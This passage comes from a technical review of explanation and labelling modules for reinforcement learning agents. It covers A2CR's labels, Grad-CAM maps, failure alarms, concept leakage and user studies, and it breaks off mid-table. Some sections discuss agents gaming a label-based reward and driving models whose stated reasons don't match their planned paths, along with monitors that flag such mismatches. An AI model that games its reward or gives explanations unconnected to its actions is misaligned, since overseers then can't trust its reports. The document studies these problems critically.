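2. Train a baseline without the module, using the same network sizes, number of frames and amount of tuning. A bottleneck needs two baselines, an unrestricted agent and one that receives the true concepts. If they score 100 and 90 and the finished agent scores 75, the restriction to concepts cost 10 points and prediction errors cost another 15. More accurate predictions can recover only the 15.

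3. For an auxiliary head, try values of λ such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with three seeds each. Include a version with the gradient blocked, which shows how accurate the labels are when they can't affect the policy. If a larger λ doesn't make them more accurate or improve the return, there is no reason to accept the risk of sharing. Zakershahrak divides each question's loss by its own running average, which makes weights easier to compare between tasks. But it also magnifies the gradient of a loss that has become small, so a head that has almost finished learning can go on disturbing the shared layers.

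4. Repeat the final comparison with new seeds, because the best of several settings will have been partly lucky. Ye and colleagues used five seeds, Raman and colleagues six, and Nasir and colleagues ten. Ten is a reasonable minimum, but the right number depends on how much the return varies from seed to seed. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, each version needs roughly 16(σ/d)² seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If σ is 4 points and d is 5, ten seeds are enough. If σ is 10 points, the developer needs 64.

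5. Report the return for every seed, including failed runs, next to the accuracy of the labels. If there are too few seeds to detect the loss chosen in step 1, the developer should report the range of losses that the results allow, since finding no clear difference doesn't mean that the module is free.

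## Using the labels to watch training and to warn of failure

Guo and colleagues propose four uses for A2CR's labels: estimating how much an agent explores, judging when its training is complete, drawing a saliency map for each category, and warning that the agent is about to fail. The failure warning would be the most valuable of these, but it has the least evidence.

### Estimating how much the agent explores

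Guo and colleagues made the trained policy's choices more random in 19 steps. At each step they added 0.001 to the probability of every action and rescaled the 12 probabilities to add up to 1. By the last step, the agent was choosing roughly a fifth of its actions uniformly at random. They ran 100 episodes at each level of randomness in each of the eight worlds and counted the Reasoner's labels.

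| Policy | Breakout | Self-improvement | Hovering | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, original | 81% | 9% | 4% | 6% |
| World 1, most random | 56% | 13% | 23% | 8% |
| World 3, original | 35% | 22% | 28% | 15% |
| World 3, most random | 22% | 21% | 45% | 12% |

The labels change with randomness. "Breakout" fell and "hovering" rose in all eight worlds, and with 100 episodes per level the changes are too large to be chance.

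Inferring the amount of exploration from the labels is harder. The original policy in World 3 produced less "breakout" than the most random policy in World 1, so a developer would need a baseline from the same world. Random actions also make the agent play worse, and a badly trained agent that hardly explores might produce the same mix of labels. Guo and colleagues didn't compare agents trained with different entropy bonuses, which a developer choosing an exploration setting would want to see.

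The term "exploration" can also be confusing. A2CR uses "state exploration" to mean a large change in the picture, which it labels either "breakout" or "prospect". In World 1, the combined share of these two labels fell from 87% to 64% as the policy became more random. By A2CR's measure, the agent explored less, presumably because an agent that presses random buttons covers less ground.

Anyone with access to the policy can calculate its exact entropy from the 12 probabilities without a module. Counting labels is mainly useful to someone who has only recordings of the game, because the Reasoner takes only the frames as input.

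### Judging when training is complete

Guo and colleagues also plotted the shares of the four pseudo-labels during training and treat stable shares as a sign that training is complete. The shares settled in the six worlds that the agent learned to finish. They also settled in World 8, although the agent always failed in the last few steps. Guo and colleagues call the training in World 8 complete but unsuccessful, and suggest changing settings such as the discount factor instead of training for longer. In World 2, which the agent also failed, the shares kept fluctuating, and the researchers recommend more training.

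Seven worlds had stable labels, but the agent failed in one of them, World 8. Stable labels suggest that the agent's behaviour has stopped changing, but only the completion rate distinguishes World 8 from the successes. Because the labelling thresholds are relative, the share of each label can also stay stable while the agent steadily improves.

Guo and colleagues don't define "stable" numerically. A developer could compare successive blocks of 100,000 steps and call the labels stable once no label's share has moved by more than two percentage points for five blocks. The reward curve may well flatten at the same time, so it would be worth checking whether this rule adds any information.

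Other signals can warn of trouble during training without a labelling module. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning agents for cyber security, describes training in which the policy's action probabilities degenerated before the reward collapsed. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) uses early growth in the value estimates to abort soft actor-critic runs that are likely to diverge. The rule helped only in the configurations the researchers had calibrated it for, and a rule based on labels would probably need similar calibration.

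### Drawing a saliency map for each label

Guo and colleagues draw their maps with Grad-CAM, a technique for explaining image classifiers. The Reasoner's last image-processing layer outputs a set of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. For a chosen category, Grad-CAM calculates how much the category's score, y, would rise if feature map Aₖ became slightly more active. It averages this over the grid to get a weight, gₖ, and then combines the feature maps:

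gₖ = average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions

M = max(0, Σₖ gₖAₖ)

Suppose two feature maps have values of 2 and 1 where a mushroom appears. If their weights for "breakout" are 0.5 and −0.3, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, so the mushroom is bright. If their weights for "hovering" are −0.4 and 0.2, the sum is −0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, which is set to zero, so the mushroom is dark. Enlarging M to the size of the frame gives the finished map for each category.

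In one printed example, an older method highlighted a cloud, while the Reasoner's map for "breakout" highlighted only a mushroom. The Reasoner's map is easier to understand, as Guo and colleagues say, but it shows what moved the Reasoner towards the label "breakout". The mushroom may have had no effect on what the policy did.

The Reasoner's input may also explain why its maps are tidier. The input is the difference between two frames, so anything that stays in the same place on the screen disappears. While the camera is still, a cloud can hardly show up on the Reasoner's map, even if the policy depends on it. Because one of the two frames comes after the action, the map can also highlight something that wasn't on the screen when the agent chose it.

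A developer can test whether the mushroom affects the policy by deleting it from the game and running the step again. If the label changes but the action probabilities don't, the mushroom affects only the module. To make a saliency map for the policy, the developer can apply Grad-CAM to the actor's score for the chosen action, but that map would need testing too.

### The evidence that switching precedes failure

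Guo and colleagues base their failure warning on the labels from one failed episode, in which the labels changed rapidly before the end. They conclude that such changes show unstable behaviour and could allow failure to be detected early. They don't report how often the labels change in successful episodes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Some switching between labels is normal, and the normal amount probably differs between levels. If the original policy's labels were drawn independently in the proportions shown above, consecutive labels would differ 33% of the time in World 1 and 73% of the time in World 3. Real labels are likely to persist for longer, but a threshold that suits World 1 could still set off constant warnings in World 3, even though the agent finishes both levels.

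The closest published test, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), monitored vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on vision-language models. The results are only indirect evidence about a labelling module, because these policies typically learn by imitating demonstrations and the monitored signals come from inside the policy. The researchers looked for internal features that are active when a nameable condition holds, such as the gripper being about to close. For each feature, their alarm tracks whether it is on, how much of the time it has recently been on, and how often it has switched on or off.

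On four simulated tasks, this alarm caught 99% of one policy's failures and went off in 3% of its successful episodes. An alarm that used all the activity in the same layers caught 95% and gave false alarms in 6% of successful episodes. The alarm based on named features typically went off 10 steps after the failure had begun, so it detected failures early rather than predicting them.

Ahmed and colleagues also removed the switching and time-on measurements together, which lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13 on two groups of tasks. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The recent history of the features clearly helped, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from switching.

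Results for a related signal are discouraging. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) introduced STAC, which measures how much a robot's successive action plans disagree, on the hypothesis that they disagree more before a failure. In a simulated task in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), STAC separated failures from successes less well than scores learned from successful episodes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on failures and the accuracy on successes. Neither STAC nor a second score based on planned actions exceeded about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

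Label switching is also unlikely to catch every kind of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) distinguishes erratic behaviour from a failure to make progress, and uses a separate detector for each. If Mario is stuck against a pipe, his labels may hardly change. A long run of "hovering" might be a better warning, but using both warnings can produce more false alarms than using either alone.

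### Turning switching into a testable alarm

A developer can measure switching as

switching rate = label changes in the last W steps / W

If W is 20 and the label has changed 12 times, the rate is 0.6. The alarm goes off when the rate passes a threshold.

The developer then has to define what the alarm should predict, such as Mario dying within the next 30 steps. An alarm that goes off when he is already falling into a pit is useless, so it shouldn't count as a successful warning. To find the point at which a warning comes too late, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, restored saved simulator states from failed robot episodes and ran the policy several times from each. They placed the point of no return at the first check after which the estimated chance of success stayed at 10% or less.

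Their own alarm, which predicts failure from the policy's internal activity, shows how hard this test is. Episodes lasted up to 520 steps, and the policy succeeded in about half of them.

| Failure probability that triggers the alarm | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
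| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Developers should choose the threshold for switching on one set of episodes and measure the reported error rates on another. Each episode should go entirely into one set, because neighbouring windows within an episode are almost identical. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) sets its thresholds using only successful episodes, which is convenient when failures are rare or dangerous. A developer could do the same by choosing the threshold at which 5% of successful episodes raise an alarm.

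That 5% has to be a rate per episode, because false alarms add up across windows. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and an episode contains 50 independent windows, about 39% of successful episodes will have at least one. The test set also has to be large enough. If 5 of 100 successful episodes have false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

A monitor that raises an alarm only when the signal persists gives fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested a monitor that flags mismatches between a driving model's written reasoning and its planned path. Requiring two flags in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Römer and colleagues instead require unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next actions to occur together.

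The switching alarm should then compete with a simple alarm on falling value, which goes off when

v(s) W steps ago − v(s) now

passes a threshold of its own. If the critic's estimate has fallen from 12 to 7 over the window, the drop is 5. *SMARLA* (2023) offers some support for this kind of signal, since it predicts safety violations by reinforcement learning agents from their Q-values. Both alarms should use the same test episodes, with thresholds that give the same false-alarm rate. With γ = 0.9, the critic largely ignores anything more than 30 steps away, so a 30-step horizon is also fair to the value alarm.

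The switching alarm may well do worse than the value alarm, because A2CR's labels depend on changes in the critic's estimate but record each change only as "high" or "low", not its size. If the value alarm catches 70% of failures and the switching alarm 60%, the developer could still test the two together, as they may catch different failures.

A third alarm should use neither labels nor values. Ahmed and colleagues compared their alarm with a rule that goes off when an attempt has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones, and found that the rule reacted much later. For Mario, the equivalent alarm would use his position in the level. The agent in World 8 always fails near the end, so an alarm that goes off whenever Mario gets there would catch every failure. A switching alarm tested only on World 8 could therefore seem to work well without detecting anything about the agent's behaviour.

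### Why most alarms can be wrong

When failures are rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if its error rates are good. Suppose that 5% of windows precede a failure, and that an alarm goes off in 80% of these and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 windows, it goes off in 40 of the 50 that precede a failure and in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct, or about 30%.

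Catching all 50 failures would raise the share of correct alarms only slightly, to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% instead would raise it to 68%.

Landeg and Tambe (2026, *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*) report a real case with almost the same base rate. They tested a small failure-predicting network attached to a robot policy on 2,772 episodes, of which 135 were failures. With a strict threshold, it flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, so about 67% of flagged episodes were failures. With a looser threshold, it flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes, so about 45% of flagged episodes were failures. Both results count whole episodes regardless of when the flag came, so some flags may have come too late to be useful.

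Whether 45% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Landeg and Tambe's robot pauses, retraces its arm's recent movement and tries again, which does little harm if the alarm was false. On the longest tasks, this reduced the failure rates of three policies by 19% to 48%. One group of shorter tasks already had 124 successes per failure, so disrupting 1% of the successes would have cancelled out the benefit of rescuing every failure.

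A false alarm does more harm if the robot has to start again from the beginning. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculated the false-alarm rate at which stopping and resetting a robot becomes worse than never intervening. Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3%. The example with 1,000 windows has 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so acting on every alarm helps overall only if a correct alarm does at least 2.4 times as much good as a false one does harm.

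The available response to an alarm also determines which failures can be prevented. For one policy, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that 14 of 66 failed episodes contained a point from which the policy had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it carried on. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34. A developer should therefore choose the response before setting the alarm's threshold, and test the two together.

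### Feeding the labels back into the reward

A developer who trusts the labels might want to reward the agent for "breakout" or penalise it for "hovering". Rogers and colleagues suggest exploring interpretable features as reward signals but haven't tested this. An agent rewarded according to its labels may learn to earn good labels instead of doing its task better.

The best evidence on this comes from language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research in which automatic checkers supply the reward, and concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the model in training can find and reproduce them. Learned checkers also lose accuracy as that model changes. If the same is true of labelling modules, high accuracy on recorded episodes wouldn't make the labels a safe reward. But the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies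 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

A2CR's labels would make a poor reward. The gain measurement already includes the reward and the change in the critic's estimate, so a bonus for "breakout" would largely count the same progress twice. The thresholds follow the agent's recent average, so the same step could earn the bonus early in training but not later. The labels would also become less useful for watching training, because a fall in "hovering" might reflect only a penalty on that label.

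It is safer for a person to use the labels to find a problem and then correct the reward in terms of the task itself. For example, if the labels show that a warehouse robot often makes little progress near one shelf, the developer can watch those episodes and, if necessary, penalise the wasted time directly.

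## Checking that the labels are accurate and describe the policy

Every use of the labels, from tracking training to raising alarms, depends on their being accurate. Checking this takes three separate tests: whether the module reproduces its training labels, whether people watching the agent would choose the same labels, and whether the labels depend on what determines the policy's actions. Guo and colleagues report none of these tests for the Reasoner.

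### Does the module reproduce its training labels?

To check the module against the labelling rule, the developer sets aside some whole episodes, runs both on every step, and counts the matches for each category separately. Overall accuracy is misleading when one category dominates. In World 1, the Reasoner labelled 81% of the trained agent's steps "breakout". If the rule's own labels have similar proportions, a module that always outputs "breakout" would be about 81% accurate.

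Suppose a module gets these results on 1,000 steps:

| Category | Steps with this training label | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 810 | 800 | 99% |
| Self-improvement | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| Hovering | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Prospect | 60 | 16 | 27% |

The module's overall accuracy is 85%, only four points better than always answering "breakout". Its balanced accuracy over the four categories is 42%, compared with 25% for the constant answer. An operator relying on it to spot "hovering" would miss 36 of 40 cases.

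The module has failed on a category if it labels steps in that category correctly no more often than it outputs that label across all steps. A module that labelled 4% of steps "hovering" at random would still find 4% of the real cases. The developer should also check how many of the steps that the module labels "hovering" have that training label.

A poor result may mean that the network needs more training, or that its input lacks necessary information. The Reasoner receives frame differences but not the reward, the critic's estimates or the shifting thresholds that the rule uses, so identical inputs can have different training labels. To find out which problem applies, the developer can train a second network that also receives the reward and the critic's estimates. If it does much better, more training on frame differences alone won't help.

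### Would people choose the same labels?

At least two people should label the same clips independently, without seeing the module's output. A random sample of 200 clips from World 1 would contain only about eight that the Reasoner labels "hovering", so it is better to draw 50 clips for each label.

The percentage of clips on which two people agree has the same weakness as overall accuracy. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

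κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both people chose labels at random but used each one as often as they did in practice. If both used the four labels in the World 1 proportions, they would agree on 67% of clips by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives κ = 0.18/0.33, or about 0.55. With four equally common labels, the same 85% would give κ = 0.80.

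*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared the model Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements of 100 written explanations of driving plans with those of four people. Gemini matched the majority 87% of the time both on whether the description fitted the camera image and on whether the justification followed from the description. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 for the first question and only 0.52 for the second. The people's agreement with one another on the second question also averaged only 0.53, so the question itself was hard.

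If people agree with each other but not with the module, the module's labels are wrong. Comparing people's answers with the pseudo-labels will then show whether to fix the rule or the network. If people don't agree with each other, the categories need clearer definitions.

The sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate. In *Drive the Thoughts*, one person made most of the judgements about whether the driving model's stated reasons were sound, and a second person independently checked ten of them. They agreed on nine, which is compatible with a true agreement rate between about 55% and almost 100%.

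Hindsight can also distort the answers. Someone who has just watched Mario die may call his last jump reckless, even if it looked sensible at take-off. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model of the same name, used a labelling tool that separated the past from the future. Annotators identified possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and used the following six seconds only to identify the decision itself.

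### What people would probably object to in A2CR

Guo and colleagues describe "breakout" as noteworthy progress, but the label covers 81% of the agent's steps, which is too many for all of them to be noteworthy. Most of those steps were probably ordinary running to the right, so the name implies much more than the rule detects. The share may be this high because the threshold for gain is an average. A few very large losses, such as deaths, pull the average down, so routine progress counts as a high gain.

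Assuming that every action is rational rules out the label "mistake", so annotators should have "mistake" and "can't tell" as extra options. If they call 8% of the clips mistakes, the module's labels for those clips are misleading even if it reproduces its labelling rule perfectly.

The four categories may also contain less information than they seem to. The corollary assumes that gain and change are independent, but the figures from Worlds 1 and 3 suggest they may not be. In World 1, the Reasoner's label implied a high gain on 90% of steps and a large change on 87%. If the two were independent, "hovering" (low gain and small change) would make up 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.013 of the steps, but the reported share is 0.04, about three times as much.

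These are again labels predicted for a trained agent, not the training labels, so the developer should repeat the calculation on logged pseudo-labels. If the association remains, many "self-improvement" and "prospect" steps could be borderline cases that people would struggle to tell apart, rather than distinct kinds of behaviour.

### Do the labels depend on what drives the policy?

A label from A2CR's Reasoner can describe a transition, but it can't distinguish between agents' reasons for it, because the Reasoner's only input is the difference between two frames. Suppose one agent has learned to chase coins and another has learned to keep moving right. If both jump at the same place and produce the same two frames, the Reasoner must give both jumps the same label, however much it is trained.

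Other designs need an experiment, such as the one proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, all at once or one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. If an explanation reflects what the network has learned, it should change. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the saliency methods in the 2018 study fully passed its checks. The others produced very similar maps whether or not the network had been properly trained.

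To apply this to a labelling module, the developer stores a few thousand transitions, randomises the policy's weights, and labels the same transitions again. The Reasoner's labels would be identical, since it doesn't use the policy. The test uses stored transitions because a randomised policy would play new games differently, which would change the mix of labels even if the module ignored the policy.

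With an auxiliary head, randomising the shared layers would probably change the labels. That would show that the head uses those layers, but not that the actor relies on the same information in them. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) compared randomisation with covering parts of the image and found that the two tests disagreed about which saliency methods were best. Randomisation is therefore better for rejecting an explanation than for proving that one is faithful.

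A more direct test is to change something the label refers to, such as deleting the enemy from a scene where the agent's jump was labelled "avoiding an enemy". If the label changes but the action probabilities don't, the label fails the test.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. These models write a reason before they plan a path, and the path can depend on the reason or on the internal processing behind it, so the models are closer to a concept bottleneck than to the Reasoner.

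For three of the models, the researchers edited the camera images to remove the object that the model had cited, then ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre that the text described.

They also edited the text and left the images alone, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since any rewording might shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

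Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the distance between the new path and the original one. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 m on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 m. For scale, they compared each effect with what happened when they blanked out the cameras.

Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, responded most to changes in the text's meaning, but the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues consider this weak, though blank cameras are an extreme comparison, and the edit moved the end of the path about 2.1 m further than a paraphrase did, which is a lot on a road. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded much more to removing the text or replacing it with filler (16% on average) than to changing its meaning (3%). *Drive the Thoughts* cites another evaluation,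 VLADriveBench, which also found that the reasoning affects Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not ORION's.

Manalu and colleagues then left the text unedited and checked whether a stated "left" or "right" matched the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's text matched in 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, or 93%. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, or 46%, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, or 49%, which is no better than chance. So AutoVLA's text describes its direction well, although its path hardly depends on the text. Alpamayo-1.5's path depends more on its text, but the text describes its direction poorly.

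The figures for the Alpamayo models may be too low. On a left-hand bend, a car that nudges right within its lane still ends up to the left of its original heading, so a check that ignores the lane could mistake the nudge for a move left. In *Drive the Thoughts*, people judged that 74 of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 plans with sound reasons matched the text. The study's automatic judges were also better at detecting mismatches when given the car's position relative to its lane.

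In a concept bottleneck, the developer can override a concept and check whether the action changes as expected. Pravetz's overrides often changed his Go agent's move, but the clusters had no names, so nobody could check whether the new move matched the new concept. When concepts have names, the developer should write down the expected action before each override. For example, if the override sets "door open" to true, the agent might be expected to walk through the doorway. The test fails if the action stays the same or changes to something the concept doesn't explain.

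### Concept leakage

An override can also mislead if a concept carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Researchers call this concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image classifier whose output for "young" also encoded the name of a basketball team, which raised its score for "male". In Mario, the output for "enemy near" might be 0.97 on solid ground and 0.91 beside a pit. A person would read both as "yes", but the actor could use the difference to decide when to jump.

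Testing the concepts for accuracy doesn't reveal this, since both values count as correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

This means that the predicted concept, Ĉ, carries more information about the final answer, Y, than the true concept, C. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true concepts allow. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model reaches 88%, the other eight points must come from extra information. A developer can compare an agent's returns in the same way, but errors in predicting the concepts can lower the return and hide leakage.

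*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, the extra information about the answer that the concepts carried, in four designs. Leakage averaged 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a probabilistic version. ECBM scored lowest, at 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A score near zero is therefore not reassuring if the model can bypass the concepts. The figures come from a single training run, and studies of leakage mostly concern classifiers rather than agents.

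In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes-or-no concepts leaked little information, but they started with much lower accuracy and improved slowly when people corrected only a few concepts. To test an agent for leakage, the developer can round every concept to 0 or 1, retrain the actor on the rounded values, and compare the returns. A large drop suggests that the original actor was using information beyond the yes-or-no answers, although some of that information may have been legitimate uncertainty. Correcting a concept in a leaky model can make the result worse, because the correction also erases the hidden information.

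### Training stated reasons to match actions

When a model's stated reasons don't match its actions, a developer can train it to make them match. NVIDIA did this with Alpamayo-R1 by rewarding consistency. A program converts the planned path into simple movements, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and works out the intended behaviour from the model's stated reasons. The reward is 1 if the speed and steering both match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't interpret the text.

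*Alpamayo-R1* reports these results for a small version of the model:

| Training | Quality of reasons (0 to 5) | Consistency with the path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With a reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for good reasons and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With an additional reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

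Rewarding only good reasons improved the text but made it match the path less well. Training any module on how convincing its explanations are carries the same risk. The consistency reward raised the match above its original level, but the score of 0.85 may overstate the match because it seems to be calculated with much the same rule as the reward.

A model can also earn this reward by adjusting its text to suit a path it would have chosen anyway. Foutter and colleagues distinguish consistency from a strict sense of faithfulness, in which replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text must produce a path that turns right. They prove that a model that is faithful in this sense is always consistent, but a consistent model need not be faithful.

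Researchers trained a critic (a judge of explanations, unlike the critic in actor-critic learning) to check five links between the camera image, the text and the path. They then used its judgments to reward a driving model. The share of outputs in which all five links held rose from 27.7% to 61.4%, compared with 43.4% when they rewarded only an accurate path and 57.5% when they rewarded agreement with expert reasons. With the critic, the path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward alone.

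Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results, so part of the improvement may reflect Gemini's biases. The researchers also added hazards, such as falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. With consistency training, the text and the path were both appropriate to the hazard in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.5%) for the model trained only for accuracy. This difference is far too small to show that consistency training makes a model safer.

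### When a description is enough

A label can be useful without describing the agent's internal computation. For example, "moving right faster than usual" can be true and worth knowing even if it doesn't explain why the agent made Mario run.

*Drive the Thoughts* offers some evidence for this view. Among the 100 plans with sound reasons, 27% of those that didn't match the text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that did. Comparing the text with the path can therefore help find dangerous plans, whether or not the text influenced the path. The percentages are rough, because only nine of the 100 plans were unsafe. The text also has to be accurate, and the full set contained another 50 plans whose reasons were unsound, usually because they cited something the images didn't support.

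A label also has to be presented as a description. An accurate module is enough to justify displaying "last step: above-average gain, large change", but A2CR provides no evidence to justify displaying "purpose: breakout". The difference matters most when conditions change, as they did when the coin moved in CoinRun.

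## Testing whether people understand the agent better

People may learn nothing about the agent even from labels that pass every accuracy check. Guo and colleagues call their saliency maps more comprehensible than older kinds, but they ran no user study, so their evidence is their own reading of a handful of printed frames.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. None of the studies described below tested a labelling module on an actor-critic agent, although one came close.

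### Ways to measure understanding

The easiest way to find out whether people understand an agent is to ask them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings only record opinions, and recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation. The table gives their main measures, together with fault-finding:

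| Task | Example with the Mario agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Choose which of the 12 button combinations comes next | What the agent is working towards; the answer may also be easy to guess |
| Identify the goal | Choose from a list what the agent learned to maximise | How the agent makes individual decisions; the researcher must also train several agents with different rewards |
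| Identify the subgoal | Decide whether Mario is heading for the coin or the far side of the pit | Whether the answer is really right, as there is no agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Find what would change the action | Choose which object to remove so that Mario doesn't jump | The value of explanations that already contain the answer |
| Find a fault | Mark the step at which the agent goes wrong | Why it went wrong, since a bad move can be obvious to someone who can't explain it |
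| Do the task better | Play the level before and after seeing the explanations | Whether people understand the agent or have just got better at the game |

Researchers can also record how long people take to answer. Response time is easy to measure but very noisy, so it is best used alongside another measure.

Scores for predicting the next action need particular care with an actor-critic agent. If the Mario agent chooses "run right and jump" on 60% of steps, someone who always gives that answer will score 60% without understanding anything. The agent also samples its actions, so if its most probable action has an average probability of 75%, nobody can expect to score above 75%. A score of 66% would then be 40% of the way from the easy guess to the best expected score.

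The choice of scenes matters just as much. On the original CoinRun levels, someone who wrongly believed that the agent wanted the coin would still have predicted its moves very well. The mistake would have shown only in scenes with the coin somewhere else.

### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested goal identification with 100 people, using the Atari game Ms. Pacman. They trained four agents with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment alive, so it learned to die quickly. All four were deep Q-networks, which learn action values and have no separate actor.

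Participants saw a frame of the game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and chose one of the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | What participants saw | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar example | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
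| Expected rewards | A chart and description of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A plain-language description of what the agent would do next | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | An image of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video helped with all four goals. With it, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about five expected from guessing. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because it was the only one with negative rewards. Participants identified that goal 50.5% of the time but averaged about 30% on the other three.

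The description of the next action seemed to work for the survival goal, where 46.5% of answers were correct. However, participants chose "survive" for 36% of all the questions with this method, so much of that score may come from a preference for that answer. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal, so participants evidently misinterpreted the maps.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated the video and the next-action description almost equally, although their accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. They rated the expected rewards lowest, but that method had the second-highest accuracy. Confidence in individual answers rose with accuracy for the video. For the next-action description, confidence fell as accuracy rose, and only 21% of the 48 very confident answers were right.

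The study has some weaknesses. Four questions per method is very few for judging an individual, some participants found the instructions confusing, and the survey had no attention checks. No group saw the frames without an explanation. The winning method is a recording of the agent playing, so its success may mean that people learn more from watching an agent than from reading about it.

The result for the next-action description is a warning for labelling modules, because people given a correct, readable statement about one action learned almost nothing about the agent's goal but felt they understood it. A2CR's labels also describe one step at a time. They might help people more, since they include whether the gain was high and a viewer would see a series of them, but a developer would have to test that.

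### Concept labels that taught people a game

The closest positive evidence comes from *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023). The system takes two consecutive states of a game and retrieves the best-matching explanation, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance", from a fixed list. Its training examples came from rules. The system is very similar to a labelling module, though the agent was MuZero, which plans by searching ahead with a learned model of the game.

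The researchers also used the explanations during training. In the board game Connect 4, the agent received an extra reward when the system recognised a useful concept, such as blocking the opponent from winning. This agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples than an agent without these rewards to reach a similar win rate. The system retrieved the wrong explanation about 14% of the time during training, but this did little harm. Rewarding these concepts is safer than rewarding A2CR's "breakout", because these concepts describe progress in the game itself.

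To test the explanations on people, Das and colleagues recruited novices to play three scored games, watch the agent play with or without explanations, and then play three more scored games by themselves. The Connect 4 study had 75 participants. Another 105 played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. Every group had 15 people. The table shows the average change in their scores, with standard deviations in brackets:

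| Explanation | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 (0.22) | −0.05 (0.19) |
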